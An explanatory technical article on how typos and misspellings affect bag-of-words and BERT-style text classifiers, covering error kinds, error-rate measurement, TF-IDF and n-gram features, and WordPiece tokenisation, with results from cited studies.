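# How typos and misspellings degrade text classifiers: BERT-style and bag-of-words models compared

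## Text classifiers, kinds of spelling error and how the damage is measured

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text. A spam filter labels an email as spam or not spam, a sentiment classifier labels a review as positive or negative, and a news classifier sorts articles by subject. Much of the text they process is typed by people and left unedited, so it contains spelling mistakes. A person who reads "a terible film" hardly notices the missing letter, but the mistake can replace a highly informative word with a string of letters that never appeared in the classifier's training examples. The size of the loss depends on how the classifier turns text into numbers, what kinds of errors occur and, more than one might expect, how researchers count the errors and measure the damage.

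Developers build most classifiers by machine learning. They gather texts that people have already labelled and divide them into a training set and a test set. A learning algorithm adjusts the classifier until its labels match the human labels on the training set as closely as possible. The developers then run the classifier on the test set and measure its accuracy, which is the share of texts it labels correctly. They keep the test set out of training because a classifier could score perfectly on its training texts by storing them.

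### Bag-of-words and BERT-style classifiers

A bag-of-words model represents a text as counts of known words and ignores their order. The developer lists the words in the training set, and each text becomes a row of numbers, one for each word on the list, nearly all of them zero. Siino, Tinnirello and La Cascia (2024) note in *The Text Classification Pipeline* that "John loves Jane" and "Jane loves John" therefore get identical representations. If a word form is missing from the list, it is called an out-of-vocabulary word, and the model drops it or maps it to a single "unknown" symbol.

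Raw counts give too much weight to words that occur everywhere. A common remedy is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which favours words that are frequent in the text and rare in the collection:

tf-idf(t, d) = tf(t, d) × log(N / df(t))

Here tf(t, d) is the frequency of term t in text d, N is the number of texts in the collection, and df(t) is the number of texts that contain t. Siino and colleagues divide the count of t by the length of the text and use logarithms to base 10; software packages differ in these details. In a collection of 1,000 film reviews, "the" occurs in every review, so its logarithm is log(1) = 0 and its value is 0. "Film" occurs in 500 reviews, which gives a logarithm of about 0.3, and "terrible" in 10, which gives 2. In a 50-word review that uses "film" and "terrible" once each, both have a term frequency of 0.02, but "terrible" has a value of 0.04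 and "film" 0.006.

A linear classifier multiplies each of these values, its features, by a weight and adds up the results:

score(d) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is the value of one word in the text, each w is the weight learned for that word in training, and b is a constant. In a sentiment classifier, "terrible" has a large negative weight and "wonderful" a large positive one, and the program labels the text positive when the score is above zero. Logistic regression, naive Bayes and the linear support vector machine, all standard methods until about 2010, share this form but differ in how they set the weights.

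BERT-style models are based on BERT, a transformer neural network that Google researchers released in 2018. Its tokeniser, WordPiece, splits text into subword pieces from a fixed list, so an unfamiliar word becomes several familiar pieces. The network gives each piece a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates every vector with information from the others. As a result, "bank" has different final vectors in "river bank" and "bank loan". In training, the network first learns to fill in missing words in a very large body of unlabelled text, which Siino and colleagues put at 3.3 billion words for BERT. Developers then fine-tune it by adding a small output layer for the labels and continuing the training on their labelled texts.

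### Kinds of misspelling

A misspelling is an unintended departure from a word's standard spelling. Kukich (1992), in the review *Automatically Correcting Words in Text*, separates typographic errors, where the writer knows the spelling but hits the wrong key ("teh"), from cognitive errors, where the writer has the spelling wrong ("recieve"). Kukich concedes that the two are often impossible to tell apart, since "recieve" might also be a slip. Sperduti and Moreo (2026), in the survey *Misspellings in natural language processing*, also count deliberate respellings, from "wooooow" for emphasis to insults disguised to get past a moderation filter. These raise a different problem because the writer chooses which word to alter.

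Most accidental errors are small. Damerau found in 1964 that about 80% of misspelled words contained exactly one of four errors. Mitton (1996), in *Spellchecking by computer*, illustrates them with the word "people": an insertion gives "peopple", a deletion "peple", a swap of adjacent letters "pepole", and a substitution "peaple". In the studies that Kukich collects, the share of misspellings with a single error was 94% in scientific databases but only 69% in a set of school essays.

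Many substitutions are neighbouring-key errors, such as "takr" for "take". In one study of typists, these made up 58% of all substitutions. Substitutions are also common on phones. *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues, 2019) had 37,370 volunteers copy sentences on their phones. Of the errors they left uncorrected, 55.6% were substitutions, 33.3% omissions and 11.1% insertions.

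Sound-alike spellings differ more from the correct word. Someone who writes "nacherly" for "naturally" changes several letters at once, and the result shares little with the correct spelling except its beginning and end. Simple programs that change letters rarely produce misspellings like this.

The remaining kind is the real-word error, where the misspelling happens to be another word, as in Mitton's example "Please complete the from in capitals", with "from" for "form". Only about half a per cent of all possible single slips in a long word list produce another word. But short, common words have many neighbours ("sat" is one letter from "set", "sit" and "sad"), and after allowing for that, the share of typing errors that produce real words may reach 16%. Among some 4,000 errors in the writing of school-leavers, Mitton found that 40% were real-word errors. A spelling checker that looks up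 each word in a dictionary misses all of these. They probably harm a classifier less than the 40% suggests, because they fell especially often on function words, such as "he" for "her", which carry little information about a text's topic or sentiment.

### Where researchers get misspelled text

Measuring the damage requires a test set that contains misspellings, which can be synthetic, natural or hybrid. Synthetic misspellings come from a program that alters letters by rule. Natural misspellings are errors that people left in real text. Hybrid misspellings are recorded human mistakes, often taken from Wikipedia's edit history, that a program substitutes for the correct words in clean text. Sperduti and Moreo use the separate term "hybrid" because an influential 2018 study of machine translation by Belinkov and Bisk had called such errors "natural".

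Most research uses synthetic errors, mainly because they are easy to produce. Real errors are rare enough that a researcher must scan a great deal of text to collect a useful number. Sperduti and Moreo know of only one purpose-built public dataset of real errors, which contains about 75,000 Reddit items and is meant for testing translation. As a result, there is little evidence on how natural misspellings affect classifiers.

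Synthetic errors imitate real ones poorly in some respects. Kukich found that 15% of the non-word errors in a body of typed conversations involved spaces: 13% were words run together ("ofthe") and 2% were words split in two. The usual generators, as Sperduti and Moreo list them, permute, swap, add, delete or replace letters inside a word and leave the spaces unchanged. People also tend to get the first letter right. In three studies Kukich reviewed, between 1.4% and 7% of errors were in the first letter, although the figure was 15% in the conversations she analyzed. A program that picks a letter at random from a five-letter word picks the first one 20% of the time. That difference could matter for BERT-style models, since WordPiece matches pieces from the start of a word.

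Some recent error generators imitate human habits more closely. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) combines random typos with confusions between particular letters, transposed vowels and phonetic guesses. Hybrid errors, taken from a list of recorded mistakes, are spelled more realistically still, but only words on the list can be misspelled, and a program rather than a person decides where the errors go.

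Besides how realistic the errors are, tests differ in where they place them. Some place errors at random, while others use a search program to find worst-case errors, which are chosen because they change the model's answer. In "This film was terrible", a single random error that is equally likely to hit any word will miss "terrible" three times out of four, while a worst-case search will usually target it. Accidental human errors are much closer to random than to worst-case, so random tests estimate the loss a developer should expect, and worst-case tests show how much damage a few wrong letters could do. Random tests also need repeating, because one draw may miss the important words. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025), a study of systems that look up documents before they answer, made five misspelled versions of every query, and the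 translation study made 20 erroneous prompts for each setting of its spelling-error generators.

### How often people misspell

There is no agreed figure for how common misspellings are. Sperduti and Moreo attribute this to differences between kinds of text and the lack of a common definition of a misspelling. Existing measurements span two orders of magnitude and do not all count the same thing.

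| Text | Error rate | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited newswire | 0.05% | words | Kukich |
| Scientific databases | 0.2% | words | Kukich |
| Handwritten essays (two studies) | 1.5% and 2.5% | words | Kukich |
| Typed conversations of deaf text-telephone users (two studies) | 5% and 6% | words | Kukich |
| Sentences copied on desktop keyboards | 1.17% | characters | Palin and colleagues |
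| Sentences copied on phones | 2.34% | characters | Palin and colleagues |

The data in the older rows predate automatic correction on phones, and only the essay studies in Kukich's group included real-word errors. The copying experiments are large and recent, but their participants copied sentences instead of composing their own.

Forum posts look like a better source, and Vertanen and Kristensson (2019) collected millions of them for *Mining, analyzing, and modeling text written on mobile devices*. Between 3.5% and 4.6% of the words were missing from a list of 330,000 English words. This is not a misspelling rate, because many of the most common missing forms were acronyms or product names ("gps", "ipad"), and many others were contractions without an apostrophe ("dont", "thats"). Such contractions would appear thousands of times in the training data of a classifier trained on forum posts.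 The count also leaves out every real-word error.

Other studies count the messages that contain an error. *WaLLM* (2025), an analysis of a chatbot on WhatsApp, reports spelling errors in 9% of the free-form queries. If those queries averaged ten words and the errors fell independently, about 1% of the words would be wrong. The gap between units can be much wider. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), which recorded brain activity while people typed, 3.9% of the keystrokes were wrong and 65% of the sentences contained an error. Its participants were not allowed to correct anything, whereas a classifier normally receives only the errors that the writer failed to fix. *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing* (2025) keeps separate rates for corrected and uncorrected errors for this reason.

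### From characters to words

Experiments on classifiers have the same trouble with units. One study changes 10% of the characters, another misspells 10% of the words, and both may call this "10% noise". The character error rate is the share of characters changed; the word error rate is the share of words that are wrong. If a program changes each character independently with probability p, a word of L letters escapes only when all L letters escape, which happens with probability (1 − p)^L. The chance that the word is hit is therefore

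1 − (1 − p)^L

For a five-letter word and p = 10%, that is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

| Letters in the word | 5% of characters | 10% of characters | 15% of characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 27% | 39% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 56% |
| 8 | 34% | 57% | 73% |
| 12 | 46% | 72% | 86% |

A test at 10% of characters therefore affects about four times as many words as a test at 10% of words. Its error rate is also far above that of ordinary writing. The highest word rate in Kukich's group is 6%, which for five-letter words corresponds to changing about 1.2% of the characters. Experiments at 10% or 15% of characters are stress tests and don't measure how typos affect the classification of ordinary text such as a customer's email.

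The five-letter word is a convention familiar from typing research, where Palin and colleagues count five characters as one word. The words in Vertanen and Kristensson's forum posts averaged just over four letters, which would lower the 41% to about 35%. The spread down each column matters more for a classifier. When 10% of characters are corrupted, "the" is misspelled 27% of the time and "terrible" 57%. Character-level noise therefore disproportionately affects long words, which tend to carry the topic or the opinion. A program that misspells randomly chosen words is equally likely to alter "the" and "terrible". Two experiments can thus misspell the same share of words but destroy different amounts of information.

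The formula assumes independent errors, but human errors cluster in particular people and difficult words, so converting a measured human rate this way gives something closer to an upper limit. The 2.34% rate on phones would become 11% of five-letter words, and the true share is probably lower. Short texts also can't always match a target rate. An eight-word query, for example, can't have exactly 10% of its words misspelled. The query-level study mentioned above aims to misspell 10% or 25% of the words, leaving the most common function words alone, but its sample query for each rate has one misspelled word in eight, or 12.5%.

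### Measuring the loss

Write A for the accuracy on clean text, B for the accuracy on misspelled text and c for the accuracy that guessing would achieve. Three measures of loss are in use or easy to compute:

- the drop in points, A − B
- the drop relative to clean accuracy, (A − B) / A
- the share of above-chance accuracy lost, (A − B) / (A − c)

c is 50% with two equally common labels and 5% with twenty. When some labels are more common than others, the sensible baseline is the share of the most common label, because a spam filter that always answers "not spam" is 80% accurate on mail that is 80% legitimate.

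The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. If typos cut a strong sentiment classifier's accuracy from 95% to 83% and a weaker one's from 75% to 65%, the strong one loses more points, 12 against 10. Relative to clean accuracy, the losses are almost equal, at 12.6% and 13.3%. With two equally common labels, guessing would score 50%, so the strong classifier has lost 27% of its above-chance accuracy and the weaker one 40%. The loss in points is useful to a developer who needs to know how many more texts per hundred will get the wrong label. The loss in above-chance accuracy reflects how much of what the classifier had learned no longer works, and it is the fairer basis for comparing tasks with different numbers of labels.

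Reports do not always make clear which measure they use. Sperduti and Moreo write of "a loss of 33 per cent accuracy" for one model, which could mean 33 percentage points or a third of the original score. A classifier that began at 90% accuracy would fall to 57% on the first reading and 60% on the second. The difference between the two readings is larger when the starting accuracy is lower.

### Errors in the test set or in the training set too

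An experimenter can misspell only the test set or both the training and test sets. Misspelling only the test set shows how much performance a classifier trained on clean text loses when its input contains typos. Misspelling both shows whether a classifier can still learn the task from misspelled text. The loss is often smaller when both sets are misspelled, but that result doesn't show that an existing classifier trained on clean text would handle typos well.

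Heigold and colleagues separated these effects in a 2018 study of translation and word tagging that Sperduti and Moreo describe. They trained one model on clean text, one on text with scrambled words, one with 10% of adjacent characters swapped and one with 10% of characters replaced, then tested every model on every variant. Performance fell noticeably when the test text contained a kind of error absent from the training text. Liu and colleagues take a model that does well on clean text but badly on misspelled text and train it briefly on misspelled examples. If its performance recovers, the original training data lacked such cases. Otherwise, the weakness more likely lies in the model itself.

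Deployed classifiers often fall between the two designs by accident. A company that trains a complaint classifier on last year's messages also trains it on the typos in them. The most common misspellings ("recieved", "dont") will already be in the training data, so only rarer ones will be new. An experiment that trains on clean text and adds misspellings only to the test set is therefore likely to overstate the company's loss in performance, even if it gets the rate of misspellings right.

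## How a misspelled word affects a bag-of-words classifier

Suppose a bag-of-words sentiment classifier scores the one-line film review "Beautiful and moving, though dull and slow in places." "Beautiful" adds 1.2 to the score, "moving" adds 0.8, "dull" subtracts 0.9 and "slow" subtracts 0.4. The other words contribute nothing and the constant b is zero, so the score is +0.7 and the label is positive.

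If the writer types "beutiful", the classifier does not find the word on its list and discards it. The model does not measure how similar two strings are, so it treats "beutiful" like any other unlisted string. The value for "beautiful" is now zero, so its +1.2 drops out of the sum. The other three words add up to −0.5, and the label becomes negative. If the program keeps an "unknown" symbol, the misspelling adds that symbol's weight instead, which is the same for every unlisted word.

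When a misspelled word drops out, the score loses that word's contribution, and the label changes only if the score crosses zero. In this review, misspelling "moving" would also change the label, by lowering the score to −0.1. Misspelling "dull" or "slow" would raise the score to +1.6 or +1.1, respectively, and misspelling "places" would not affect it. Some misspellings correct a wrong label by removing a misleading word, so accuracy can fall by less than the share of labels that change.

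Most TF-IDF programs also normalise for length. They divide every value by the square root of the sum of the squared values, so that a long text does not get a more extreme score merely because it has more words. If the four opinion words start with equal values and the rest of the sentence is ignored, each has the value 1/√4 = 0.5 after normalisation. When "beautiful" drops out, the remaining three each have 1/√3, or about 0.58. Their contributions grow by about 15%, and the score is −0.58 instead of the −0.5 it would be without rescaling. If b is zero, the rescaling can't change the label, because it multiplies the whole score by a positive number. If b is +0.55, it can, because the score after the misspelling would be +0.05 without the rescaling and −0.03 with it.

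### Why long texts lose less

The classifier changed the review's label because one word contributed more than the whole margin. A longer text usually has several words that point to the same label. If each of these keywords independently has a 0.4 chance of disappearing, which is roughly the chance for a five-letter word when 10% of characters are corrupted, a text with one keyword loses all its evidence with probability 0.4. With three keywords the probability is 0.4³ = 0.064, and with ten it is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001.

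Real texts have less protection than this. A classifier can get the label wrong long before the last keyword is lost if the remaining words favor a different label. The losses are also not independent when the writer doesn't know the correct spelling. Someone who thinks "beautiful" is spelled "beutiful" will misspell it every time, so ten mentions of one word protect a text less than ten different words do.

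Topic classification of long documents benefits most from redundancy. A news article about the grain market is likely to contain "wheat", "tonnes", "harvest" and "exports", several of them more than once, and all of them fit the same category. A one-sentence review may have only one opinion word. If that word is misspelled, as in "The service was terible", the classifier is left with "the", "service" and "was", and the label depends on the constant and the small weights those words happen to have. A short review may also have opinion words on both sides, like the film review above, so the margin is small even before a word is misspelled. Good results on misspelled news articles are therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier will handle misspelled one-line reviews.

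Repushko and Chepel (2026), in *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?*, measured the effect of text length on the classification of ancient Greek papyri. To find out how accurately software must read a papyrus before a classifier can sort it, they trained classifiers on clean editions and tested them on copies with scattered letter errors. In sorting papyri by document type, the best classifier kept 90% of its clean score with up to 3% of characters wrong in fragments of under 100 letters, and up to 15% in longer ones. For the easier task of telling documents from literature, the limits were 10% and 25%. A hundred letters is about 20 English words, and many reviews and chat messages are shorter than that.

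### Misspelled news articles and newsgroup posts

Agarwal, Godbole and colleagues (2007) ran the most detailed test of word-based classifiers on misspelled text in *How Much Noise in Text is too Much*. They used two standard collections. Reuters-21578 contains newswire articles labelled by subject, and 20 Newsgroups contains about 20,000 posts from 20 discussion groups. They used two versions of the Reuters collection, one with the 10 largest categories and one with 90.

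A program called SpellMess added the errors. It picked a set percentage of the words at random and changed each one by inserting, deleting, substituting or doubling a letter, or by swapping two letters. The percentages are therefore shares of words, not of characters. For substitutions, the program used a keyboard map to choose the wrong letter from the eight surrounding keys, most often from the same row.

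Two classifiers took part. One was naive Bayes, restricted to the words with the highest information gain, a measure of how much the presence or absence of a word reduces the uncertainty about the category. The other was a support vector machine (SVM) that used all the words. In one series Agarwal and colleagues misspelled only the test articles, and in the other they misspelled the training articles at the same rate. They raised the rate in steps of 10% but published figures only for 0%, 40%, 70% and 100%. The SVM's accuracy on Reuters was as follows:

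| Categories | Training text | No errors | 40% of words | 70% of words | 100% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | clean | 86.2% | 85.1% | 81.4% | 39.3% |
| 10 | misspelled too | 86.2% | 86.4% | 84.8% | 83.5% |
| 90 | clean | 85.6% | 82.9% | 77.7% | 38.3% |
| 90 | misspelled too | 85.5% | 82.5% | 79.0% | 75.9% |

When 40% of words were misspelled, a classifier trained on clean text lost 1.1 points of accuracy with 10 categories and 2.7 with 90. Ordinary writing has far fewer misspellings than that. The published figures omit the losses at 10%, 20% and 30%, but they were probably small. Accuracy collapsed only when every word contained an error. The loss was probably greater with 90 categories because the small categories have fewer training articles and so fewer reliable keywords.

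Naive Bayes behaved much the same. On the 10 categories it lost little or no accuracy at 40%, however many words it used, and only slightly more at 70%. When the training text was misspelled too, a short word list gave poor accuracy even at 40%, but with 5,000 to 10,000 words the classifier still found usable patterns at 70%. On 20 Newsgroups accuracy was lower throughout, but the results followed a similar pattern.

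The Reuters result owes a good deal to the dataset's vocabulary. An early draft of the study lists the most informative words, and the top ten include "cts", "net", "shr" and "qtr", which are standard in company earnings reports, as well as "wheat", "trade" and "tonnes". Such words recur often in the articles of their category. Even after SpellMess had altered 40% of the training words, eight of the original ten were still in the top ten, though each was less informative. The information gain for "cts", for example, fell from 0.28 to 0.22. In 20 Newsgroups, where the evidence is spread more thinly over a wider vocabulary, the most informative word, "windows", had an information gain of only 0.10 on clean text, about a quarter of the best Reuters word's.

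Apostolova and Kreek (2018) point out in *Training and Prediction Data Discrepancies* that Agarwal and colleagues never trained on misspelled text and tested on clean text. A company would face this situation if it trained a classifier on old, carelessly typed records and then applied it to edited documents.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested their classifiers on real customer-service text. One dataset held notes on about 25,000 calls, which call-centre agents had typed under time pressure, with misspellings such as "DELVERD" and "RECIVED". Naive Bayes sorted these notes into 7 categories with 85.9% accuracy and into 100 categories with 82.6%; the SVM reached 88.3% on the 7 categories. Accuracy was lower on customer emails in 50 categories, at 60.1% for naive Bayes and 65.6% for the SVM. It was lowest on feedback forms from three businesses, at 58.3%, 47.9% and 47.6% for naive Bayes and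 59.1%, 53% and 47.8% for the SVM. The study mentions text messages as a source of noisy text but reports no accuracy for them.

These figures can't show how much real misspellings lowered the scores, because nobody had made corrected copies of the texts for comparison. The labels were also unreliable. When two specialists labelled 200 feedback comments and did the same again a week later, their labelling was not reproducible 53% of the time, and the same specialist failed to repeat their own choices 35% of the time. No classifier can score well against labels that inconsistent, whatever the spelling. Sperduti and Moreo take the study as a sign that misspellings mattered little for sorting edited documents by topic, which is well supported. They add that emails, blogs and text messages were somewhat different, but these experiments don't show how different.

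A more recent experiment used an error rate closer to that of careless human typing. Hassan, Wong and Woh (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, trained logistic regression on TF-IDF values to sort biomedical abstracts into prevention, treatment and epidemiology, with 10,000 examples in all. They then added substitutions, insertions and deletions that imitate scanning errors. Each word's chance of error was 0.15 divided by the square root of its length, or 7.5% for a four-letter word and 5% for a nine-letter one. The macro-F1 score, which balances missed texts against false assignments and gives every category equal weight, fell by less than one point, from 0.7732 to 0.7654. Abstracts are fairly long and full of technical terms, so this too is a favourable case.

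### Errors made by recognition software

Before much informal text was available, researchers studying noisy input mostly used scanned or handwritten documents. Vinciarelli (2005), in *Noisy Text Categorization*, trained a linear SVM with TF-IDF on clean Reuters articles and tested it on two kinds of corrupted copy. For one, a program randomly changed between 2% and 10% of the characters to roughly imitate optical character recognition (OCR). For the other, people copied out 200 articles by hand, and a handwriting recogniser converted the pages back into text.

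The share of wrong words ranged from about 10% to about 50%, but average precision varied much less, from roughly 95% down to 85% on the 200 articles. Precision is the share of articles assigned to a category that belong there, and recall is the share of the category's articles that the classifier finds. Noise made no statistically significant difference on the 200 articles until recall passed 70%, but on the full test set the loss was already high once recall passed 50% to 60%. The classifier still ranked the easy articles correctly, but not the difficult ones. Noise affected long articles less because, according to Vinciarelli, they repeat the relevant terms, so some copies survive.

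When Vinciarelli set a minimum score for each category in advance, precision stayed about the same, but recall fell for both the handwritten articles and the full test set. This is because an article that loses keywords scores lower, so it may fall below the minimum for its own category, but it gains no points that would lift it above the minimum for another.

That holds only if the corrupted word disappears. A random change of letters nearly always produces a non-word, which the program drops. But the handwriting recogniser could output only words from a 20,000-word dictionary, so each of its mistakes replaced one real word with another. The classifier did worse on the handwritten articles than on any of the simulated scans. When Vinciarelli compared several measures of noise with the classifier's results, the best predictors gave more weight to false words than to lost ones. The evidence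 is thin, since it comes from a few noisy versions of the same 200 articles, and only one version had many false words. Still, it fits the mechanism. Like a lost word, a false word removes one contribution, but it also adds another that may point in the opposite direction.

Neither kind of noise closely resembles human error. Vinciarelli regards the random changes as a stand-in for manual typing as well as for OCR, but they don't depend on keyboard layout, they alter the first letter as often as any other, and they affect each occurrence of a word independently. They also corrupt long words most often, so in the simulated scans the share of useful terms lost was higher than the share of all words lost. The handwriting recogniser misread short words more often, so its word error rate was higher than the share of useful terms lost. Its output is closest to human errors that produce another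 real word, or to the output of an automatic corrector that always picks some dictionary word.

### When the misspelling does not disappear

Real-word errors that people make also add false evidence. The letters f and g are next to each other on the keyboard, so someone may type "a gun film" instead of "a fun film". A classifier that sorts films by genre then counts a word that suggests crime instead of one that suggests comedy. Such errors often occur in function words, so many bag-of-words systems limit the damage by deleting those words before counting the rest.

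A bag-of-words model treats a misspelling as just another word, so a misspelling can also be useful evidence if it is common enough in the training texts. If "beutiful" occurs in 30 training reviews and 27 of them are positive, the algorithm gives it a positive weight of its own. This is how the SVM in the Reuters experiment could still reach 83.5% with every word misspelled in both training and test articles. SpellMess often produced the same misspelling of a short word more than once, because a short word offers few possible errors. "God" has only two pairs of adjacent letters to swap, compared with nine in "government". In the 20 Newsgroups training posts, "gdo" was already among the ten most informative words when 70% of the words contained errors, and at 100% it ranked first. "Teh" had the same role in the Reuters list.

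Real misspellings recur much more often than SpellMess's do, because people share spelling habits and gaps in their spelling. Agarwal and colleagues note that customers and call-centre agents use the same abbreviations and make the same common mistakes. Still, the number of variants can be very large. *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection*, which deals with notes typed at emergency departments, reports 43,909 pairs of a misspelled word and its correction, against a vocabulary of 20,115 words, or more than two misspellings per correct word on average. A bag-of-words model trained on the uncorrected notes could have a word list about three times as long, and each variant would take some training examples away from the correct form.

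TF-IDF favours rare words, so it can give a misspelling a higher value than the correct spelling. In a collection of 1,000 film reviews where "beautiful" occurs in 100 and "beutiful" in 2, the IDF (base-10 logarithm) is 1 for the correct spelling and about 2.7 for the misspelling. The misspelling gets nearly three times the value, but the classifier has only two examples from which to learn its weight. If both reviews are negative, it may learn to treat "beutiful" as evidence of a bad film.

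Developers guard against this by leaving rare words off the list. Apostolova and Kreek, for example, kept only words that occurred more than five times and in fewer than half of the documents. This filter removes most one-off misspellings and keeps frequent ones like "recieved", which is usually what the developer wants. But it can also remove a correct word. If a technical term occurs seven times in the training set and two of those are misspelled, only five correct occurrences remain, too few to pass the filter. The classifier then ignores the term in every future text, even when it is spelled correctly.

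Stemming, which cuts words down to a common stem, repairs some errors by accident. Vinciarelli used the popular Porter stemmer, which turns "connection", "connecting" and "connected" into "connect". If a recogniser misreads "yields" as "yield", or a typist drops the final s, the stem is the same and the classifier loses nothing. The stemmer also reduces both "moveing" and "moving" to "move". Errors in the stem itself remain, and so do some errors in the ending. For example, the stemmer removes "-ful" from "beautiful" and leaves "beauti", but it has no rule for the "-full" in "beautifull". A later rule deletes only the extra l, leaving "beautiful", which doesn't match "beauti".

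### Counting pieces of words instead of whole words

A more dependable remedy is to change what the model counts. A character n-gram is a run of n consecutive characters, and a classifier can use TF-IDF values of n-grams exactly as it uses those of words. "Beautiful" has seven three-letter n-grams, or trigrams, and "beutiful" has six:

| Word | Trigrams |
|---|---|
| beautiful | bea, eau, aut, **uti**, **tif**, **ifu**, **ful** |
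| beutiful | beu, eut, **uti**, **tif**, **ifu**, **ful** |

The two forms share the four trigrams in bold. If the +1.2 that "beautiful" contributes in the film review were spread evenly over its seven trigrams, the four shared ones would contribute about +0.69. The score would then be +0.19 instead of −0.5, and the label would remain positive.

The even spread of weight is a simplification. "Ful" also occurs in "awful" and "dreadful", so a sentiment classifier would probably give it little weight, while the more distinctive "eau" is one of the three trigrams that the typo destroys. The misspelling also introduces "eut", which occurs in "neutral" and "lieutenant" and may have a weight from those words. An n-gram model can therefore count a little false evidence along with the true, whereas a word-based model would have discarded the misspelled word. Longer n-grams are more distinctive but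 break more easily, because a single wrong letter can spoil up to n of them. When errors are scattered over 20% of characters, about half of all trigrams and a third of all 5-grams survive, the same rates as for words of three and five letters.

Switching from words to character n-grams need not reduce accuracy on ordinary text. *Challenges in Discriminating Profanity from Hate Speech (2018)* compared the two kinds of feature without adding spelling errors. Single words gave 77.5% accuracy, character 4-grams 78.0% and trigrams 77.2%, against 50.1% for always choosing the most common label. The gain from 4-grams is too small to justify the switch by itself, so the case for them depends on how they perform on misspelled text.

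Higgins, Brew and colleagues (2014), in *Is getting the right answer just about choosing the right words?*, used character n-grams alongside words and stems to score students' short answers from a competition. The answers averaged between 23 and 59 words, depending on the question. They call n-grams "insensitive to spelling errors", which is an overstatement, as the three lost trigrams of "beautiful" show, and they did not measure the effect separately. Horbach, Ding and Zesch (2017), in *The Influence of Spelling Errors on Content Scoring Performance*, studied it using answers from the same competition. Their main finding is that scoring methods that use both words and character n-grams are robust up to the frequency of errors found in those answers. This is some of the most relevant evidence available because the texts are short and the error rate comes from real students. However, the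 finding covers both kinds of feature together, so it doesn't show how much of the robustness comes from the n-grams.

Repushko and Chepel provide the fullest measurements at higher error rates. One of their classifiers was logistic regression on TF-IDF values of letter sequences from one to five letters long, trained on clean text. When sorting 1,776 papyri into four document types, it had a macro-F1 of 0.909 without errors and kept at least 90% of that score up to an error rate of 12.5% of characters, which would misspell about half of all five-letter words. The score then fell to 0.678 at 20% and 0.163 at 30%, close to the 0.121 that always answering with the most common type would have scored. The same method was much steadier at distinguishing documents from literature, still scoring 0.796 at 30%. Repushko and Chepel attribute this to differences in vocabulary throughout the texts, which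 mean that scattered errors do little damage.

Those errors were synthetic and evenly scattered. Repushko and Chepel also ran the classifier on a real recogniser's output for 220 papyri, and on artificial copies that matched the number of errors in each papyrus. The score was 0.861 on clean text, 0.823 on the real output and 0.501 on the artificial copies. The errors in the real output came in runs, which left longer stretches of correct text between them, so 60% of the four-letter sequences survived, compared with 37% in the copies.

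Human misspellings also cluster, so scattering errors evenly may exaggerate the effect of misspellings on an n-gram model too. But the parallel is loose, because a recogniser can misread a whole damaged word, and five errors in a row then do little more damage than one. A typist usually makes only one error in a word, often near the middle, where it changes the most n-grams.

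## How BERT-style models split a misspelled word

A bag-of-words model discards "beutiful" because the string is not on its word list. BERT also uses a fixed list, but that list includes word fragments and single letters, so its tokeniser can represent almost any string. The misspelled word stays in the input as a sequence of pieces that may never have appeared in that order in the model's training data. Whether this is better than losing the word depends largely on the pieces.

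### The WordPiece procedure

BERT's standard English list has 30,522 pieces, a size that *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025), a study of scrambled words, also used for its own models. Some pieces can only start a word. Others, which the list marks with "##", can only continue one, so "s" and "##s" are separate entries. The tokeniser first splits the text at spaces and punctuation marks and then treats each word as follows:

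1. Look for the whole word on the list. If it is there, output it as one piece and stop.
2. Otherwise, drop letters from the end, one at a time, until the remaining string matches a piece that can start a word. Output that piece.
3. Take the letters that are left over and find the longest "##" piece that matches their beginning. Output it.
4. Repeat step 3 until no letters remain.
5. If nothing matches at some point, replace the whole word with a single "unknown" symbol. With English letters this hardly ever happens, because every letter is on the list by itself.

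*Noisy Text Data* (Kumar, Makhija and Gupta, 2020) gives the example of "nature" mistyped as "natuee". The correct word is in the tokeniser's vocabulary, so it stays in one piece. For the misspelling, the tokeniser finds no match for "natuee", "natue" or "natu", so it outputs "nat" and moves on to the remaining "uee". The vocabulary has no "##uee" but does have "##ue", and "##e" completes the word, which is now split into "nat", "##ue" and "##e". The tokeniser never revises an earlier choice or compares "natuee" with "nature".

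Splitting a word is not harmful in itself. "Communicates" is not on the list either, and the tokeniser splits it into "communicate" and "##s", which fits its meaning. Some correctly spelled words seem to benefit from being split. *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* (2024) used BERT's vectors to estimate how similar pairs of words are in meaning. The estimates tended to be more accurate for words with more pieces, even though the splits often ignored the words' real structure. BERT had the chance to learn what the pieces of a correctly spelled word mean together, but "nat", "##ue" and "##e" rarely or never appeared in a row in its training text.

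Both "nature" and "communicates" come from a review sentence in which Kumar and colleagues misspelled four of the twelve words:

| Correct word | Pieces | Misspelling | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| its | its | 8ts | 8, ##ts |
| and | and | abd | abd |
| rather | rather | rathee | rat, ##hee |
| nature | nature | natuee | nat, ##ue, ##e |

"Abd" is in BERT's vocabulary, so the tokeniser keeps it as a single, wrong piece. It splits "Rathee" into "rat" and "##hee", and the first piece is the same one it would produce for a sentence about rats. Such typos give BERT misleading pieces, much like the false words produced by Vinciarelli's handwriting recogniser. BERT's later layers can at least take the "##hee" into account, which a word count cannot do.

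### From pieces to a label

Each piece has its own vector, which the model learned in pretraining and looks up by the piece's number on the list. The lookup doesn't use spelling, so nothing built into the model connects "nat" with "nature". But Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, found that pretraining teaches models some spelling. They trained a second program to spell pieces from their vectors alone and tested it on pieces it had not seen. The vectors of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and of the text generator GPT-2 each held enough information to spell up to a third of the list correctly. In principle, a model could use this knowledge to relate a misspelling to the intended word, but it would also have to learn to combine the spellings of several pieces.

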